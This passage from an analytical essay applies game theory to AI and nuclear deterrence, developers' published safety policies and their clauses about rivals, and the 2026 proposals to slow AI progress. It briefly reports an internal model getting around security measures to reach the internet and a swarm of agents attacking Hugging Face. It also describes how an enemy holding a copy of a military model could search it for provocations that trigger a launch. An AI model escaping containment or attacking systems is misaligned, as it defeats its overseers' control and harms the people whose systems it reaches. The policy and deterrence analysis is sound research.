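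Each model played itself only once, and a second game might have gone quite differently. All three developers have since released newer models, as Payne expected. His results are best read as examples of what such systems can do, and they illustrate most clearly how rivals exploit a player known for restraint.

### Asking the same question five times

A larger study suggests that the models' choices are also less consistent than a few games can show. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They expanded these into 9,514 questions by changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences about the stakes, then asked each model every question five times.

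In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional or nuclear force, or using either. They recommended threatening or using nuclear force in 8% to 23% of responses, depending on the model. No model recommended using nuclear force in 2% or more of its responses.

This looks very different from Payne's simulation, where at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 95% of games. One reason is that each game contains many decisions. If each of 30 decisions carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. The rest of the gap is probably because conflicts already under way tend to escalate and the game's rules reward aggression. So a model that seems cautious when answering a single question may still be dangerous over a long crisis.

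Research before 2025 found similar behavior in older models. Jensen and colleagues recount that Rivera and colleagues reported in 2024 that most of the models they tested escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. The models in these studies are now obsolete, but newer models are still unpredictable.

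In Jensen and colleagues' benchmark, a model gave the same answer to an escalation question in all five runs only 43% of the time. This rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, so some of the variation may come from the order rather than chance.

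### Whether an enemy could read the machine

Perimeter's rule has three short steps. An enemy who learned them would know almost everything about how the system worked except what the officer in the bunker would do. A language model's behavior can't be summarized this way, and, as with KataGo, an enemy who knows which model is running can't tell from that what it will do in a new crisis.

An enemy with a copy of the model could learn its rule even if its choices vary randomly. The enemy could run it many times and estimate how often it chose each action, just as an attacker at the airport could learn how often the patrol was at each terminal. If the dangerous response is rare, detecting it takes many runs. For example, if a model recommends a nuclear strike one time in ten, there is a 59% chance that the strike won't appear in five runs. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it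 at least once.

A greater difficulty is that the enemy would not know the model's inputs. Averaged across the eight models, the share of nuclear recommendations was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States, in otherwise identical situations. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the share by as much as 8 percentage points for one model. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A military system would have its own instructions, secret intelligence reports and perhaps extra training, any of which could change its recommendations. An enemy with a copy of the model could therefore test it thousands of times and still make a bad forecast if the test inputs differed from the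 real ones.

This is a poor basis for deterrence, because a government that can't tell which of its actions would trigger the machine doesn't know what to avoid. It might become more cautious about everything, as the British MPs perhaps did, or decide that the machine is too dangerous to leave running.

Publishing the model would help honest rivals understand it, but it would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate it. Like the attackers who beat KataGo, an enemy with a copy of a military model could search for its weak points, such as a provocation that never triggers a response. A militia that wanted a war could search for an incident that makes the model launch. Keeping the model secret makes such searches harder, but it also prevents rivals from checking what the model is committed to do, as with the Soviet Union's Perimeter system.

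A short, hard-coded rule is easier to announce and check. Schwartz and Horowitz also consider some errors less likely in such a system than in one based on machine learning, whose decisions are particularly opaque. But a short rule copes badly with situations its designers did not foresee, which is the main reason for wanting a more intelligent system.

### Pledges of human control

So far, governments have mostly promised not to hand nuclear decisions to machines. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) describe the progress since their 2024 article on the subject as modest. They add that the Pentagon does not currently prioritize bringing AI into nuclear operations and is more interested in using it for planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

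Researchers disagree on whether Russia, which built Perimeter, has promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues include it among the seven of nine nuclear-armed states that have done so "in some form", but Schwartz and Horowitz write that it has made no such pledge. They may disagree because a loose statement counts as a promise under one definition and not the other.

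The latest promise goes beyond nuclear weapons. After talks in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

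Bessent's wording is open to interpretation. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should take part in "any military decisions" made by "SI", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI, and that it should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The first phrase covers a drone choosing a target, but the second may not. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds also counts as "involved". The two governments can therefore act quite differently while each claims to be keeping the agreement.

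It would be hard to check whether either side was keeping a pledge of human control, since software can change overnight. But the temptation to cheat depends on what the automated system is for. A state that wants to frighten its rivals with one has to reveal it, and would then be breaking its pledge in public. A secret system can still be useful to a state that wants to be sure of retaliating after its leaders are dead, as Perimeter may have been to the Soviet Union. Pledges of human control are therefore more likely to prevent automated blackmail than to prevent secret systems for retaliation.

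### What the human adds

The value of having a human in the decision depends on whether that person can tell a false alarm from a real attack. Suppose a warning system always detects a real attack, but also gives a false alarm in one crisis out of 100.

| Who decides | Launches by mistake | Answers a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| The machine alone | 1% of crises | 100% of the time |
| An officer who approves 95% of reports without checking | 0.95% | 95% |
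| An officer with independent evidence, who rejects nine in ten false reports and one in five true ones | 0.1% | 80% |

An officer who approves nearly everything satisfies the promise of human involvement but prevents hardly any mistakes. This is a realistic danger because people tend to trust computers too much, which researchers call automation bias. Petrov doubted his computer, but a successor with a more impressive system and less time might trust it. The same problem arises if an AI system only advises, or only selects the evidence that reaches a president.

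The officer with independent evidence prevents nine out of ten mistakes. The officer also lowers the chance of retaliation to 80%, but that is still far above the one in six needed to deter the attacker in the earlier example. For a state that wants only to deter a nuclear attack on itself, having a careful human make the decision is therefore worth the small loss of credibility.

Carrying out the threat against Britain over Estonia, by contrast, would risk Russia's destruction for the sake of a conquest, and a human leader might well refuse at the last moment. If the chance of a launch under human control were only one in 20, a machine could make the threat up to 20 times as likely to be carried out. Human control weakens an aggressor's threats much more than a defender's, so an aggressor has the most to gain from refusing to promise it.

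## AI developers' published rules about their rivals

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have published safety policies that describe what each company will do as its models become more dangerous. Parts of these policies depend on what other companies do. The companies wrote the policies mainly for governments, the public and their own staff, but competitors can read them too. A competitor considering slowing down wants to know whether the others would also slow down or would pull ahead.

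### From a promise to pause to a conditional rule

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

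Anthropic dropped this approach in February 2026 with version 3.0. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. By the time a slower laboratory study finished, more powerful models were available. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. Anthropic also doubted that one company could build the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

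Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it will not promise to do alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. It says this has not happened yet.

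As a decision rule, the 2023 pledge resembles always cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since a competitor could race without changing what Anthropic would do. The new policy is closer to doing whatever the competitor does. A conditional promise can be better because it gives the other side a reason to be careful, but it also lets every developer blame someone else.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post defending the change, Karnofsky (2026) expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast". Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. If so, a competitor who had read that warning in 2023 could have predicted something like version 3.0. But in making this defence, Karnofsky also concedes that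 the original promise was less binding than it looked.

Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some changes loosened it. In October 2024, the company lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, it dropped the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards, and put that standard into effect the same month. Other changes tightened the policy. In April 2026, for example, a revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. A competitor therefore has to predict how the policy will change as well as what Anthropic would do under the current text.

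### Anthropic's clauses about competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has had an appendix on competitors since version 3.0. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the appendix contains three commitments, two of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress.

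| Clause | When it applies | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Matching | Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall level of safety, and to delay until it can |
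| Imitation | Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies. In April 2026 it also clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

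The following is an inference from the wording about how a competitor might respond, not a report of what any competitor has done. Suppose Anthropic is eight months ahead and considers three months a significant lead. If its competitors keep working and it cannot yet show that its model is safe, the lead clause commits it to at most five months of delay. A competitor that wants to catch up can therefore gain at most five months from the delay. Anthropic does not say how large a lead it considers significant, so competitors cannot work out the real figure.

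A competitor might also try to prolong the delay by appearing further behind than it is. Secrecy alone would not work, because the clause requires clear evidence that competitors are behind. If a competitor hid its progress, Anthropic might conclude that the clause no longer applied and carry on. The evidence requirement protects Anthropic from being tricked into waiting, but it also lets one secretive developer end the delay for everyone.

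The matching clause is even more fragile. One careless developer at the frontier releases Anthropic from it, however careful the others are. Suppose five competitors are each 90% likely to be careful, independently of one another. The chance that all five are careful is 59%. If Anthropic also has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence of each one's care, the chance that the clause applies falls to 19%. Developers far behind the frontier don't count, which reduces the number that must be careful. Still, each competitor knows that its own caution will probably not be enough to bind Anthropic, so the clause gives it only a weak reason to be cautious.

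Under the imitation clause, a competitor that develops a much better safeguard can expect Anthropic to try to match it, even if it is expensive, as long as it would cost Anthropic about the same as the competitor or less. This rewards developers who want their methods to spread. But Anthropic does not promise to delay, so it could release a new model before the safeguard was ready.

Anthropic's clauses look better to a competitor that would prefer to be careful and may cut corners only because it fears that a more reckless developer will win. The lead clause gives this competitor some assurance that Anthropic would use a lead to make its models safer, so falling behind Anthropic is less frightening. The competitor has no wish to exploit a delay by Anthropic and may even welcome one. Anthropic hopes such commitments will prevent an accidental "race to the bottom", provided that other developers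 also invest in showing that they are being careful. Competitors would also need to check that Anthropic was following its rules, which they cannot do from the published text alone.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind reserve the right to do

Other developers have also tied their policies to their rivals' behaviour. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

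Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company recommended its measures to the industry as a whole and said they would protect society only if all relevant organisations took similar ones. It added that its own adoption of the measures might depend on whether others did the same.

These clauses have different defaults when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's requirements stand until it has confirmed that a rival has released something dangerous, so its safeguards stay in place if nobody can tell how careful a new competitor is. Anthropic's matching commitment does not begin until it has strong evidence that every relevant rival is careful, so in the same situation it is free to continue, subject to the plans it has promised to follow whatever others do. Google DeepMind left itself free to decide either way.

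All three companies can argue that they add little to a danger others have already created. If every developer acts on this argument, the total risk can escalate as the prices set by the two programs on Amazon did. Suppose five developers each pose one unit of risk, and each permits itself up to half of the combined risk posed by the other four. Each rises to two units, then four, and the total doubles every round. If each permitted itself only a fifth of the others' combined risk, the total would instead shrink by 20% a round.

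OpenAI's condition about overall risk would prevent the first step if OpenAI applied it honestly. Anthropic relies more on procedure. When the industry's total risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with others, it must publish the comparison, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to alert the public. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both approve. These requirements make it more embarrassing for Anthropic to use the comparison as an excuse, but they don't prevent it from doing so.

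### Restraint in the Stag Hunt

How a competitor responds to such rules depends on what it would gain by racing. In the Stag Hunt, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag to a hare, as long as the others stay. The game could look like this for two AI developers.

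| | Column restrains itself | Column races |
|---|---|---|
| **Row restrains itself** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Row races** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

These payoffs are the same as in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, except that racing against a restrained rival brings 1 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner would share in any disaster caused by its haste. Mutual racing is still a Nash equilibrium, but mutual restraint is now one too. If Row thinks Column will hold back with probability q, Row expects 3q − 1 from restraint and q from racing, so restraint is better if q is above 1/2.

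The rule "I will do as you do" therefore places very different demands on its owner in different games.

| Game | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | What the owner must bind itself to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | Race | Hold back | Both halves of the rule |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Race | Race | Hold back when the rival does |
| Stag Hunt | Hold back | Race | Nothing |

In the Stag Hunt, an agent that always makes its best reply is already following the rule. The flexible driver did badly in Chicken but does well here, because a rival who can read the driver's rule will choose restraint, and both will get 2. Each side needs only a good reason to believe that the other has these payoffs, not a contract or a deposit.

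Anthropic describes its situation in terms that resemble a Stag Hunt: it would match careful competitors but would not promise to hold back while others race. Another company might see a competitor's pause mainly as a chance to take its customers, which is the temptation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A third might think one reckless project is survivable but two are not. It would then be playing Chicken, and would slow down when it saw a rival speed up.

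Two companies with different payoffs can still both hold back. Suppose Column has the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs but must choose first, and Row has the Stag Hunt payoffs and will see what Column does. Row does best by matching Column's choice, so Column gets 2 by holding back and 0 by racing, and it holds back. But this works only if Column cannot change its mind afterwards, and an AI company can speed up again at any time. If Column does so without Row noticing, it gets 3 until Row finds out.

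Restraint is harder in larger groups. If any one of five rivals can spoil the outcome for everyone else by racing, a developer with these payoffs should hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that all five will. If the rivals decide independently, each must be more than 87% likely to hold back.

### When information about rivals raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which the first team to build a powerful AI system wins. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down but make its system more likely to be safe if it wins. The paper finds that hostility between teams and a larger number of teams can each increase the danger. It concludes that giving teams information about their rivals or themselves also makes the race more dangerous.

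In a small version with two teams, each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A team that takes precautions of size s scores its skill minus s. The higher score wins, and the winner's system is safe with probability s. Each team considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

| What the teams know | Precautions in equilibrium | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, not even their own skill | 1/2 | 50% |
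| Only their own skill | Half of a team's own skill | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | The leader's equal its lead, and the other team takes none | 67% |

When neither team knows anything, each has an even chance of winning. If a team's level of precaution is s, adding a small amount d raises its expected payoff by d/2 through greater safety and lowers it by d × s through a lower chance of winning. These effects balance when s is 1/2. When both teams know everything, the weaker one drops all precautions to catch up, so the leader can stay ahead only if its precautions are no larger than its lead, which averages 1/3.

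In this example, all of the extra risk comes from learning about oneself. Learning about the rival as well leaves the average risk unchanged, but makes the risk in each race depend heavily on how close the race is. The chance of disaster is 40% if the leader is ahead by 0.6 and 95% if it is ahead by 0.05. The lead clause in Anthropic's policy follows a similar pattern, since the company promises to use its lead for safety and to stop delaying once the lead is gone. In the model, a selfish leader would do the same without a promise.

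Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model races in which the stronger performer does not always win. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. They also find that when competitors learn each other's capabilities, they tend to compromise less on safety if they are far apart and more if they are close.

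This affects what companies should disclose. A published safety policy mostly reveals intentions, while a benchmark score or an announcement of a new model reveals capability. In a Stag Hunt, learning that rivals intend to be careful can only help, but learning that they are three weeks behind may not help. In these game-theoretic models, information about capability does the most harm when developers know they are close, as the leading American developers already do.

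### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for others. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that their governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei noted that some kinds of agreement between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

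The evaluators matter most for letting rivals read a company's policy, because they could report whether the company was keeping to its stated pace. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, another competitor, responded favourably. Parekh (2026) adds in the newsletter *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed and that Washington called the idea a hoax.

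Karpf pointed out that the proposal came from the leading company, which gives competitors a reason to be wary. If everybody slows down equally, the leader stays in front, so even a leader that cared nothing for safety might propose it. A better test of its concern for safety is whether it slows down alone, because it would then lose part of its lead.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they agreed developers should have internal controls, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and an independent board committee. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI, which may be why Huang could sign.

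The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it as only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

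This objection is more serious in a Prisoner's Dilemma than in a Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, an unenforced statement can be enough, because each company learns from it what the others expect, and the companies can clear up misunderstandings at regular meetings. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, every signatory would still gain by neglecting its promise. The accord's external auditors would then matter more than its moral force, but only if competitors could learn what the auditors found.

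### Going first

OpenAI and Anthropic have both since delayed some model training. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security measures to reach the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. The same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

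Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposes a law that would impose a similar wait on every frontier developer, and suggests 60 to 90 days. Competitors can infer from the difference roughly how much longer Anthropic would wait if they had to wait too. Parekh notes that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

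In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei argues that six weeks is a "substantial" delay because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size.

The real setback may be much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the 14-day training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If Anthropic kept up the delay as AI came to do more of the research, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The longer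 delay that Amodei wants in law would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

The delay is a weak signal because its cost is small. A sunk cost reveals a leader's resolve only if a less determined leader would not incur it. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Other news may have contributed, but if investors reward a short delay, a company that cared little about safety might also announce one. The evaluators inside Anthropic probably provide better evidence of its intentions, because they can report things the company would rather hide.

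Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, since he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He thinks even an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks safety needs many years, far more than the American lead could provide.

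Suppose the payoffs are those of the Stag Hunt and the United States thinks there is a 40% chance that China will hold back if the United States races. Racing then has an expected payoff of 0.4, and pausing is better only if it raises China's chance of holding back above about 47%. If the chance stays at 40%, pausing has an expected payoff of only 0.2. If China's payoffs are instead those of the Prisoner's Dilemma and it expects the United States to keep pausing whatever China does, China will race and the United States will get −1.

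Lifland's plan limits this loss, because America would resume if China did not cooperate. But the plan is public, and a government that wanted to catch up would have a reason to prolong the talks without intending to agree. A fixed deadline for the talks would limit how much it could gain by stalling.

Amodei argues for a "race to the top", in which a successful company's good practices spread because recruits and customers prefer them. He accepts that this works best for the leader and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. A competitor that reads the strategy this way can expect Anthropic to speed up when a rival releases a new model, even if Anthropic would also copy a rival's new safeguard.

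### Deterrence by sabotage

States might instead threaten to stop each other's projects by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to sabotage the attempt. A rival could begin with spying and covert interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the fear of sabotage already discourages such attempts, and that states should make this deterrent more stable by clarifying how they would escalate and keeping data centres away from cities.

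Credibility is less of a problem here than in nuclear deterrence. A state that expects to lose its independence if a rival succeeds may prefer sabotage to waiting, so in Schelling's terms it is issuing a warning rather than a threat. Suppose sabotage is certain to work, and the state would lose 20 units if the rival succeeded but 5 through retaliation if it sabotaged the project. Sabotage is worthwhile once the project is more than 25% likely to succeed.

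Neither side can easily tell when a project reaches that point. A developer who thinks its rival will tolerate a 50% chance of success may provoke an attack at 30%. A rival whose estimate is 15 points too high will attack a project whose real chance of success is only 11%. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligent AI, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence of this kind needs clearer and earlier red lines.

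Amodei describes AI self-improvement as a broad spectrum that starts with mundane uses, such as writing code to filter data, so a developer could advance along it in steps too small to justify an attack. This makes it hard to draw a line at the point where AI begins to improve itself without human help, though that is the obvious place for one. Anthropic has revised its own definition of the threshold for automated research twice since version 3.0, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Anthropic has complete access to its own records, whereas a foreign intelligence service would have to make the same judgement with far less information, and a mistake would have much worse consequences.

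Some vagueness may be tolerable, since NATO has deterred attacks on its members despite being vague about its response. But an armed attack is usually easy to recognise, while the decisive step in an AI project might be a change in how a few thousand chips are used. A developer who feared sabotage would also have reason to hide its work and fortify its data centres, and a nervous rival could take either as proof that the attempt had begun.

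A limit on computing power would be easier for states to observe than a limit on capability. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach a certain capability. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but they cannot show how much of its computing goes to research and how much to serving customers. A state that relied on such a cap would still need inspectors inside to tell a violation from heavy customer use.
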